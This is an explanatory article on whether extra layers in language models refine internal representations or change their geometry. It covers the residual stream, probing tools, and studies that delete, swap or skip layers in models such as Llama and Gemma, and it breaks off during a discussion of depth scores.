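# Scale and depth in language models: whether more layers refine representations or change their geometry

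## What a layer does, and how refinement differs from a change of geometry

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, word fragment or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different learned weights. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers, and GPT-3 had 96.

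Larger models usually have more layers, and models with more layers tend to do better. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the benchmark scores of 132 openly available models and found that the number of layers predicted the score even after they controlled for other aspects of scale. This correlation doesn't show what the extra layers do. They may build structure into the model's internal representations that a shallower model lacks, or they may only add precision to structure that the shallower model already has.

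### The residual stream

Before the first layer, the model uses a table to convert each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). Each layer then adds another vector to it. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. The model's width is the number of coordinates in the stream, and its depth is the number of layers.

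A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give to that token and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the token's vector. Without attention, a model could only predict the next token from the present one, which is enough to put "Obama" after "Barack" but not to use the earlier words in a sentence. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies by a second matrix.

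With h(l) for the stream as it enters layer l, the update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of the attention sublayer, computed from h(l), and m(l) is the output of the feed-forward sublayer, computed from h(l) + a(l). Both sublayers work on a normalized copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, so the stream itself only ever undergoes addition. After the last layer the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. This yields one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

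Each layer adds to the stream, so subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it gives the layer's contribution, a(l) + m(l) = h(l+1) − h(l). The final vector is the initial token vector plus the sum of all these contributions. A researcher can compare the length of one contribution with the length of the stream it joins, or check whether it points along the stream or against it. A researcher can also leave the contribution out, by setting h(l+1) equal to h(l), to see what depends on it. This is called layer skipping. After a skip, the next layer in a transformer still receives a recognisable stream that lacks one term, whereas in a network whose layers replaced their input, it would usually receive a kind of vector that never occurred in training. Skipping a layer does change the later contributions, because each layer computes its output from everything that earlier layers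 have added.

The additive update rule is compatible with both refinement and rearrangement, because a sum can turn a vector in any direction. Which of the two layers do is therefore an empirical question. A layer that adds −h(l) plus some new vector, for example, replaces the stream entirely. Elhage and colleagues found hints that real models do something like this on a small scale. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, which may serve to delete information that earlier layers wrote. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to inferring refinement from the additive form alone when it attributes both the preservation of information and its incremental refinement across depth to that form.

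### Why depth limits the number of serial steps

Within one forward pass (the computation that produces a single token), layer 20 can use the results of layers 1 to 19, at its own position and at earlier ones, but not the results of later layers. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one must therefore fit its steps into the available layers. More width lets a model do more computations in parallel but does little for a long chain of dependent steps. Later layers' results can reach earlier layers only through the output token, which the model takes as input on the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use this fact to argue that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through the text the model writes.

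A layer contains several elementary operations in sequence, and one can count them. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the longest chain of two-input operations in a standard transformer as roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width and S the length of the text in tokens, with the logarithms rounded up. For 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens this comes to 80 × 86 = 6,880 steps. Doubling the layers doubles the figure. Doubling the width raises it only to 7,200, because a sum over twice as many numbers needs just one more round of pairwise additions.

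By this measure, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown little among open models in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. These counts are upper limits on the number of steps a model can perform in sequence, and a trained model may use far fewer.

### The two hypotheses

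A set of concepts, such as a few dozen emotions, can be represented as points in the residual stream at a given layer. Each point is the average of the stream over many texts that express one concept, with the individual texts scattered around it. The geometry of the set consists of the angles and distances between the points and the number of directions they occupy. The coordinates themselves do not matter, because one could rotate the entire stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behavior.

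Under the refinement hypothesis, extra layers keep this arrangement and make it more precise. The scatter around each point may shrink, or the output probabilities may sharpen. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which keeps the order but puts more probability on the top option. Under the other hypothesis, extra layers change the arrangement. Concepts that were close together move apart, or the set spreads into new directions.

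Each hypothesis can be about a single model or a pair of models, and it can be true in one case and false in the other. Within a single model, we compare an earlier layer with a later one. To compare a small model with a large one, researchers usually match layers by relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the number of layers, so layer 13 of 26 corresponds to layer 23 of 46. Suppose a large model rearranges its concepts a great deal between its early and late layers, but has the same arrangement as the small model at every relative depth. Then the large model's layers change the geometry, but its extra layers add no geometry that the small model lacks.

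Csordás and colleagues ask a closely related question about computation: whether deeper models combine features into higher-order results that shallow models cannot reach, or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. Weight decay gives some reason to expect the latter. Developers usually train with it, and it is nearly the same as a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) argued that such a penalty favours many small changes over one large change. If the penalty on a change is roughly proportional to the square of its size, a change of size 1 in a single layer incurs a penalty of 1, whereas ten layers that each make a tenth of the change incur 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 in total. This argument concerns how a model distributes a given amount of computation, so it leaves open whether a deeper model also does more computation.

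### Three concepts in a plane

Three concepts with the vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (0, 1) can illustrate how refinement differs from a change of geometry. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Here the cosine is 0.8 for a and b, 0 for a and c, and 0.6 for b and c.

Suppose also that examples of each concept scatter around its point in a bell-shaped cloud, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction, and that a classifier separates a from b with a boundary halfway between their points. The points are 0.63 apart, so the boundary is about one standard deviation from each, and the classifier gets about 15% of the examples wrong.

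| Change | a and b | a and c | b and c | Errors between a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Rotate and double everything | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Halve the scatter | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Third coordinate: +1 for a, −1 for b, 0 for c | −0.1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.02% |

Rotating and doubling everything, including the scatter, changes every coordinate but nothing else. Halving the scatter is a refinement because it makes the concepts much easier to tell apart without changing the cosines. Adding the third coordinate changes the geometry because a and b go from being the most similar pair to the least similar. The new coordinate might record a property on which a and b differ and which the first two coordinates did not capture.

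Classification improves in both of the last two rows, so either hypothesis would predict better accuracy at a later layer or in a larger model.

Sharpening fits the definition of refinement less neatly than shrinking scatter does. The final normalization removes the length of the stream vector, so a layer cannot raise the model's confidence by doubling the whole vector. It has to enlarge the part that the output matrix uses relative to the rest, which usually shifts some angles a little. Real layers are likely to fall between pure refinement and a pure change of geometry, so the size of the shift matters more than whether there is one.

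### Three instruments

The logit lens, which comes from *interpreting GPT*, treats an intermediate vector as though it were the final one. Take h(l), apply the model's own final normalization and output matrix W, and apply softmax:

p(l) = softmax(W · Norm(h(l)))

The result is a probability for each token in the vocabulary, which one can compare with the model's actual output. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the intermediate distributions often came close to the final one well before the last layer, and described the later layers as "refining" earlier guesses. This refinement concerns the prediction at one position, and does not establish that the arrangement of a set of concepts stays fixed over the same layers. The lens also depends on the coordinate system. If each layer first rotated the stream, the cosines between concepts would stay the same but the lens would produce nonsense.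 This is one reason an early layer may contain information even when its lens output is unreadable.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations at one layer to read off a chosen property. For a property with two values it takes the form

P(property) = σ(w · h(l) + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets w and b. The usual practice, which *LPASS* (2025) describes for language models, is to put one probe after each layer; the property can be as plain as the number of lines in a piece of code. Testing each probe on examples outside its training set gives an accuracy for every layer. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which reported that linear separability rose steadily from layer to layer.

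Probe accuracy often rises across layers and then levels off, as does the agreement between the logit lens and the final output. A plot with this shape is called a saturation curve. The plateau shows that the readout has stopped improving, but later layers may still be changing the representation.

The similarity table addresses geometry most directly. For concept vectors v₁ to vₖ at one layer, it holds the cosine of every pair:

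T(i, j) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

Two layers, or two models of different widths, then yield tables of the same size, which can be compared. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) made the general case for this approach in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They argued that a measure of similarity should ignore rotation and uniform scaling but not every invertible linear map, i.e. every reversible stretching and shearing of the space. One reason is that if there are at least as many coordinates as items, and the items' vectors are linearly independent, some invertible map will carry any such arrangement onto any other. A measure that ignores all these maps therefore cannot tell the arrangements apart. This applies to a few dozen concepts in a stream with thousands of coordinates.

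How similar two tables appear depends on the method used to compare them. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine between the two. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) takes the rank correlation of the entries off the diagonal, which measures only how closely the tables agree on the order of the pairs by similarity. For the three-concept example before and after the third coordinate, the cosine of the full tables is 0.81, and the rank correlation is −0.5. The cosine is high largely because of the diagonal, where every concept has a cosine of 1 with itself; without the diagonal it falls to 0.40. The diagonal is a far smaller part of a table with many concepts, but even then a high score under one method may not mean a high score under another. Neither method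 detects the halving of the scatter, because the tables use only the averages.

### Depth and width grow together

None of these instruments can isolate the effect of depth when the models being compared also differ in other ways, as released models nearly always do. For example, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) lists 26 layers for the 2-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma 2 family, 42 for the 9-billion and 46 for the 27-billion. The 27-billion model has roughly three times the parameters of the 9-billion but only four more layers, so most of the added parameters must come from larger layers.

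Models of different sizes can also differ in how they were trained. Google trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models by distillation, in which a model learns to match a larger model's output probabilities, and trained the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch. If the largest model has a different geometry from the others, its four additional layers are only one possible explanation, and probably not the first to consider.

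## Removing and reordering layers in trained models

If the later layers of a trained model only refine the earlier layers' result, deleting some of them should do little harm. Two groups tested this on open models in March 2024. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored each layer by the similarity between its input and output, a measure they called Block Influence, and deleted the layers that changed their input least. This worked better than existing, more elaborate methods of pruning, which shrink a model by removing parts. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted blocks of consecutive layers. They could remove about half of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama 2 70B before its score on a standard exam collapsed.

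These results made deep layers look dispensable. Later work has largely confirmed them for exams of that type, but not for arithmetic or code.

### Deleting blocks of layers

Gromov and colleagues reasoned that if the stream changes slowly over some stretch of layers, the layer after that stretch would receive nearly its usual input without it, so deleting the stretch should do little damage. Their procedure looks for such a stretch:

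1. Choose n, the number of layers to delete.
2. Run the model on sample texts and, for every block of n consecutive layers, measure the angle between the stream that enters the block and the stream that leaves it.
3. Delete the block with the smallest average angle, and feed the stream that used to enter it straight into the layer that follows.
4. Fine-tune the shortened model briefly to repair the mismatch at the join, a step they call healing.

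The measure in step 2 is the angular distance

d(l, n) = (1/π) arccos( h(l) · h(l+n) / (|h(l)| |h(l+n)|) )

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. A cosine of 0.95 between input and output gives a distance of 0.10. They took the vectors at the last token of each text, because only that position can draw on the whole text. Healing used 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text, little enough for a single GPU.

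Researchers deleted layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers, then tested them on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. As they deleted more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they deleted 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in Alibaba's Qwen family. Larger models generally tolerated more deletion.

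The smallest distances were mostly among the deeper layers, except for the very last layer, which changed the stream a great deal. Gromov and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler method, which keeps the last layer and deletes backward from the one before it, without measuring distances. This method did badly before healing, even when it deleted few layers, but after healing it did about as well as the distance-based method. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the deleted block and does not teach the model new knowledge. The result also means that angular distance matters less than one would expect from the procedure, at least when fine-tuning follows.

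A small distance limits how far a block can change the geometry. If every vector turns by at most 9° (a distance of 0.05), the angle between any two of them changes by at most 18°. But if all the vectors share a large common part, a block with a small distance could still rearrange the differences between concepts. For example, when the vector (10, 1, 0) becomes (10, 0, 1), it turns by only 8°, but the part that sets it apart from the common direction turns by 90°.

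### Exam knowledge survives, arithmetic does not

The 2024 experiments already showed signs of damage. Gromov and colleagues found that the healed models' error in predicting ordinary web text rose slowly and steadily with every layer deleted, even where MMLU accuracy was flat. They also tested Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Both scores fell as soon as they deleted any layers. MMLU accuracy stayed fairly flat even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so answer length did not seem to be the problem. The researchers suggested that deeper layers matter less for storing knowledge than for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

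In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the loss from removing layers fine-tuning can undo. They deleted a quarter of the layers from four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each on answers that the intact model had written. This usually worked better than fine-tuning on answers from public datasets. With the best recipe, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write a solution, a program or a summary. The other three models kept 46–53% on the written tasks.

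Fine-tuning all of the pruned models' weights on GSM8K's training problems restored only part of their accuracy on its test problems. The pruned Llama model solved 51.5% of the test problems, up from 0.9% right after the deletion but far below the intact model's 79.3%. The pruned Qwen 2.5 7B reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the intact model, and the pruned Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

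Some pruned models make elementary errors, such as multiplying 32 by 6 and getting 364. To test arithmetic without requiring a long written answer, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answer is a single digit, and compared only the scores of the ten digits. Average accuracy still fell to 29% after they deleted a quarter of the layers, and fine-tuning recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the milder cases, accuracy fell from 60% to about 50%.

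Much more training may not be enough either. The public model Minitron-4B-Depth keeps half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and was then distilled on about 94 billion tokens, but it still did not recover the original model's accuracy on these sums. The comparison is loose because Minitron's makers chose its layers and trained it differently, and they report better results after further training on mathematics and code. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible.

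When they deleted only two layers from Llama and Qwen, the models kept about 85–90% of their original performance on written tasks and ran 10–15% faster. Models of this size, then, tolerate losing roughly a quarter of their layers on multiple-choice questions, but only a layer or two on mathematics and code. Larger models may tolerate more, as they did on MMLU, but Llama 2 70B lost accuracy on GSM8K from the first deletion.

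### Deleting or swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, intervened on one place at a time and did no fine-tuning. They either skipped a layer or swapped it with its neighbour, so that layer 5 ran before layer 4, and then checked how often the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same. They did this for every layer of eight models:

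| Family | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | 12, 24, 36, 48 |
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 24, 24, 32, 32 |

With one layer skipped or two swapped, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. This range apparently excludes the first layer, since skipping or swapping it severely disrupted every model and spread the predictions thinly over many tokens. The last layers were also sensitive, though swapping the final two had little effect on the GPT-2 models. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than skipping one.

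The swaps provide evidence about how many steps a model performs in series. If layer 5 needed the result of layer 4, running layer 5 first should ruin its output. The model's top prediction usually survives a swap, so the work of many neighbouring layers apparently does not depend much on their order. *Transformer Layers as Painters* compares the layers to painters who take turns on one canvas. The picture survives if a painter in the middle of the line misses a turn or trades places with the next. Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual stream lets many short paths through the network contribute to the same output. Loss measurements can test this explanation separately.

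Even at 72% retention, the model changes more than a quarter of its top predictions after losing one layer. The robustness of middle layers in predicting typical text also does not extend to every task, and an average over such text can hide heavy losses on rarer tasks. When Shrestha and colleagues deleted single layers from three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, some deletions had almost no effect, while others caused sharp drops in mathematics and coding. The critical layers sat at different depths in different model families. Without layer 23, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B often failed to close its parentheses when it wrote code. Summaries of news articles mostly stayed close to their original quality.

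### The four proposed stages of inference

Lad and colleagues proposed that a model works through four stages to explain why the ends of the stack are sensitive and the middle is not. They used sixteen models, the eight above and eight more from the Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

They call the first stage **detokenization**. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names that the tokenizer may have split. Attention in these layers falls mostly on nearby tokens, and an early attention head in Pythia 2.8B gathers the pieces of words such as "shenanigans" at their last token. The first layer works almost as an extension of the initial token table, so removing it gives later layers a kind of vector they never received in training.

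In the second stage, **feature engineering**, the model builds up the meaning of each token in its context. Probes were trained to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Their accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. The logit lens still gave vague predictions at these depths, so the model seems to represent the meaning before converting it into a prediction of the next token.

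**Prediction ensembling** begins around the model's midpoint. During this stage, the logit lens output steadily approaches the final prediction, and the feed-forward sublayers contain more and more "prediction neurons", whose output weights raise the scores of a few particular tokens. These neurons are most common at about 85% of the model's depth. In the last stage, **residual sharpening**, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. When the researchers ran a block of five late layers twice, the final distribution became more concentrated, as one would expect if those layers sharpen whatever prediction they receive.

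Residual sharpening is close to refinement as defined earlier, whereas feature engineering adds structure. If the scheme is right, a single model does both, at different depths. Lad and colleagues also compared representations across layers, using a similarity measure that ignores rotation and uniform scaling. They found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar representations, and larger differences between blocks. This fits the scheme, since the geometry appears to stay fairly steady within a block and change between blocks.

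The evidence for the stages is uneven. Deleting and repeating layers directly tests the stages at the two ends of the stack, while the evidence for the middle stages comes mostly from probes and neuron counts. These show what is present at a given depth, but not that the model uses it there. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate and allow that one layer may take part in several stages. The scheme also does not specify what a deeper model gains from its extra layers. If a 12-layer and a 48-layer GPT-2 pass through the same stages at the same relative depths, the larger one has about four times as many layers in each stage.

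### What removability proves

A model that scores as well without a layer may still have lost abilities that the test does not require. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned half of the individual weights in Qwen3-8B and gave the model the same questions in two forms, once with four answer options and once with none. Of the questions that the intact model had answered in both forms, the pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer produce the answer for 28%. In those cases the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth in a vocabulary of about 152,000, so pruning had lowered the answer's rank without erasing it. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model gave its single most likely answer, but the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers was right barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. These figures do not apply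 to removing whole layers, though doing so could cause a similar gap between picking the right option and producing the answer.

This looks like the loss of a refinement, because the candidates remain but the model no longer ranks them precisely enough. The arithmetic failures are harder to explain this way. The test used by Shrestha and colleagues is itself nearly multiple choice, since there are only ten digits to choose from. The pruned models still failed it, probably because they had lost part of the calculation.

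Layers may also be removable one at a time but not together. Suppose the right token needs a score of 3 to beat its rivals, and the rest of the model gives it 2 while two layers each add another 2, for a total of 6. Removing either layer leaves 4, which is enough because the other layer remains, but removing both leaves 2, and the answer changes. This kind of redundancy could explain why MMLU scores stay flat over a long series of deletions and then suddenly collapse.

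Some pruning methods now take such dependencies into account. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) credits this for better results on a set of deliberately difficult reasoning questions. Shrestha and colleagues tried a greedy version that deletes the layer whose removal hurts least, retests all the remaining layers, and repeats. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this preserved 58% of the GSM8K score after fine-tuning, compared with 33% when they selected layers by Block Influence. For Llama 3.1 8B, it preserved 65%, compared with 76% for Block Influence, so retesting after each deletion does not always select better layers to remove.

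A third possibility is that the rest of the model reacts to the deletion. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention sublayers while a model recalled facts, and found that another sublayer would compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for such backups. They also found late feed-forward sublayers that lower the score of the leading token. These sublayers may lower it less when the deletion has already reduced it, which would restore some of the loss.

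The final normalization alone can produce part of the compensation. Suppose the stream has a component of 4 toward the right answer and 3 in other directions. Its length is then 5, and the answer's share after normalization is 0.80. Deleting a layer that contributed 1 toward the answer and 0.5 in other directions leaves 3 and 2.5. The component toward the answer shrinks by 25%, but its share after normalization falls by only 4%, to 0.77. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, found this kind of recovery across model families and sizes, though it was imperfect and noisy. The change in the output after a deletion is therefore the layer's contribution minus an unknown amount of repair.

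Layers also respond to one another when none has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the contributions of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the stack. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

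This complicates the deletion results in two ways. First, removing a layer presumably also removes the correction aimed at it, so the net loss is smaller than the layer's contribution. Second, the angular distance across a block measures only the net change, so it understates the work of layers that partly cancel each other. The understatement is modest at a cosine of −0.2, where two contributions of length 1 sum to a length of 1.26, compared with 1.41 at right angles. This mechanism can't explain all the deletion results, because it is absent in GPT-2, whose middle layers Lad and colleagues found easy to remove.

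A model's failure after losing a layer doesn't show that the layer held the missing knowledge, either. After Llama 3.1 8B lost a quarter of its layers, fine-tuning on a public set of instructions and answers left its MMLU accuracy at 24%, about the level of chance. When Shrestha and colleagues used the same instructions with answers from the intact model, the pruned model scored 66%, or 97% of the original model's score. The 24% comes from an earlier study, so other details may have differed, but the fine-tuning seems unlikely to have taught the model the material for MMLU's 57 subjects. The knowledge was probably still in the remaining layers, and the model fine-tuned on the public answers could not use it.

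Which layers count as redundant depends on the test. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, cites work by Kim and colleagues on Llama and Qwen in which the apparently redundant layers changed substantially with the objective used to find them. Most of these tests also measure only the effect on the next token, so they miss what a layer contributes to later tokens. Csordás and colleagues measured that contribution separately.

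Whether a layer can be removed therefore does not show whether it refines the geometry or changes it. In the earlier example of three concepts, one change added a third coordinate that moved a and b apart. Deleting the layer that made this change would raise the errors between a and b from 0.02% to 15%, but those between a and c only from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a benchmark that tested only a against c, the layer would appear nearly useless, although it had rearranged the concepts. Conversely, a layer that only halves the scatter changes no angle between the concepts, but a model that has to distinguish a from b would perform much worse without it.

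## What the second half of Llama 3.1 70B contributes

Csordás and colleagues measured what each layer adds to the residual stream and which later computations depend on it, rather than scoring a model after deleting layers. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and mostly on ten GSM8K problems, because mathematics is especially sensitive to changes in the layers.

Several of these measurements change at about the same depth, near the middle of the model. Csordás, Manning and Potts concluded that the second half mostly adjusts next-token probabilities and doesn't build results for other layers to use, and that the model doesn't solve problems by combining the results of subproblems. There is good evidence that the layers' role changes near the middle, at least in this model, but the evidence against composition is weaker, and other researchers have traced cases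 of it.

### The size and direction of each contribution

The relative size of a layer's contribution is the length of the vector it adds, divided by the length of the stream that enters it:

r(l) = |a(l) + m(l)| / |h(l)|

One would expect r to decline somewhat with depth. The stream gets longer as layers add to it, but each sublayer reads a normalized copy, so before training all sublayers produce outputs of the same expected length. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, r would be about 0.22 after 20 layers, 0.16 after 40 and 0.13 after 60. Training can offset this decline by giving later layers larger weights, although weight decay discourages that.

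Llama 3.1 70B departs from this smooth curve. The relative size stays high through the first half, drops sharply around the middle, and remains low until the last few layers, where it rises again. The drop is largest in the attention sublayers, which suggests that the second half moves less information between positions.

The direction of a contribution is its cosine with the stream:

c(l) = (a(l) + m(l)) · h(l) / (|a(l) + m(l)| |h(l)|)

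Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine near zero as writing new content, a negative cosine as erasing existing content, and a positive cosine as strengthening it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and it turns positive again around the middle. The negative stretch is consistent with Patrawala and colleagues' finding that layers in the first two-thirds of many models partly undo the previous layer's contribution.

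This reading works for a single feature but can fail for a mixture. Suppose the stream consists of two features, A and B, of equal strength and at right angles. A layer that removes A and doubles B contributes −A + B. The cosine between this contribution and the stream is 0, which looks like new content although the layer added none. A layer that removes A and writes a new feature C contributes −A + C. Its cosine is −0.5, which reflects the removal of A but gives no sign of C. Csordás, Manning and Potts acknowledge this limit. They add that models probably use superposition, in which a model stores more features than the stream has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. A new feature may then look like a stronger version of an old one.

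A positive cosine is also a poor guide to how much a layer changes the geometry. The final normalization removes differences in the stream's length, so the total contribution can affect the output only by changing the stream's direction. For a contribution one-tenth as long as the stream, changing the cosine from 0.3 to −0.3 increases the turn only from 5.3° to 5.6°.

The drop in relative size is more informative because it limits how far any one layer can turn the stream. But small turns can add up over the second half's forty layers. Forty turns of 3° would total 120° if they were all in the same direction, and about 19° if their directions were unrelated. Neither measurement compares the angles between concepts, so together they show that late layers take smaller steps, but they don't show that the arrangement of concepts stays fixed.

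### The current token and later tokens

To find out which layers build on one another, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with layer s skipped. Writing h′ for the stream in the run with the skip, the relative change in the contribution of a later layer l is

E(s, l) = |(h(l+1) − h(l)) − (h′(l+1) − h′(l))| / |h(l+1) − h(l)|

This is 0 if layer l adds the same vector as before, and 1 if the change is as long as the vector itself. A separate measure, |y − y′|, gives the effect on the output, where y and y′ are the lists of output probabilities in the two runs.

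Skipping a layer in the first half changed the contributions of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers but changed the output probabilities about as much. The late layers therefore seem to work largely independently of one another, each adding its own adjustment to the prediction.

A variant of the experiment skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only after that position. This isolates what a layer computes at one token that later tokens use. Apart from a few layers at the very top, skipping layers in the second half of the model this way had almost no effect on the contributions of later layers or on the output probabilities.

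| Layer skipped | Later layers, all positions | Output, all positions | Later layers and output, later positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first half | Large effect | Large effect | Clear effect |
| In the second half | Small effect | Large effect | Almost none, except near the top |

Some of the contrast follows from the architecture. A layer's result at one position can reach a later position only through the attention sublayers of the layers above it. Layer 79 has only one layer above it and layer 80 has none, so influence on later tokens must fall to zero by the last layer. The architecture doesn't require the steep drop at the middle, where forty layers remain that could carry information to later positions, so that drop is a finding about the trained model.

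The experiment also holds the text fixed, whereas when a model writes, its late layers help choose each token, and that token affects everything that follows. But the second half doesn't seem to leave intermediate results in the residual stream for later positions to use.

Skipping a layer in the second half has little effect on later layers partly because each layer's contribution is small. If a layer adds a vector 5% as long as the stream, skipping it changes the next layer's input by only about 5%, so the next layer's output should probably change little. The skipping result and the drop in relative size are therefore not entirely separate pieces of evidence. The output probabilities can still change a lot, because a small shift may decide between close candidates. Two tokens with logits of 10.0 and 9.8 share their probability 55 to 45, and raising the lower logit by 0.4 reverses the split.

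All these effects are maxima over positions and prompts. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because some late layers may matter only rarely, when a problem calls for a deep computation. Using the maximum makes the low values more convincing, since even the most affected position depended little on the late layers. But a single token in one of ten problems can produce a high value, so a layer that scores as important for the current token may be unimportant for most tokens.

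*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) supports the same conclusion with a different method. Its experiments disrupted the vectors of all the earlier tokens from some layer onward and tested whether the model could still complete a prompt. Some disruptions froze the vectors, while another replaced each one with a random vector of the same magnitude. On questions about capital cities, the models tolerated freezing after about 15 layers, roughly half their depth, and the harsher disruptions after about 20–25. By then the last position apparently held most of the information needed for the answer.

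The logit lens output changes at about the same depth in Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás and colleagues compared this output at each layer with the final prediction, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and the number of top five tokens they share. Near the middle, the divergence starts to fall and the overlap rises sharply. This supports the view that the second half works on the current prediction. It is weaker evidence that the second half does nothing else, because the lens only shows what the output matrix can already decode.

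Contributions grow again in the last few layers, so the layers don't simply make ever smaller adjustments. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, saw something similar in smaller models that completed short stories about families. Under the logit lens, words for relatives had very high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the model, but in the final layers that probability dipped and the distribution spread out. They suggest that the last layers restructure the distribution, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

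The halfway change also appears in the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. In the 70B model, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made all layers somewhat more important for later tokens, but the contrast between the halves remained. The conference version of the study by Csordás and colleagues adds the OLMo 2 family. The effect is weaker in Qwen 3. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly build on one another's results from previous tokens, and integration across tokens starts only around layer 40, so the change does not happen halfway through every model.

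### Do harder problems use deeper layers?

A model that solves a problem in successive steps should need more layers when there are more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a quantity they call the depth score:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions, averaged over the layers above l. Another version uses the effect on the output at later positions. The score is the average layer index, weighted by effect. If four layers had effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score would be 2, and with the effects in reverse order it would be 3.

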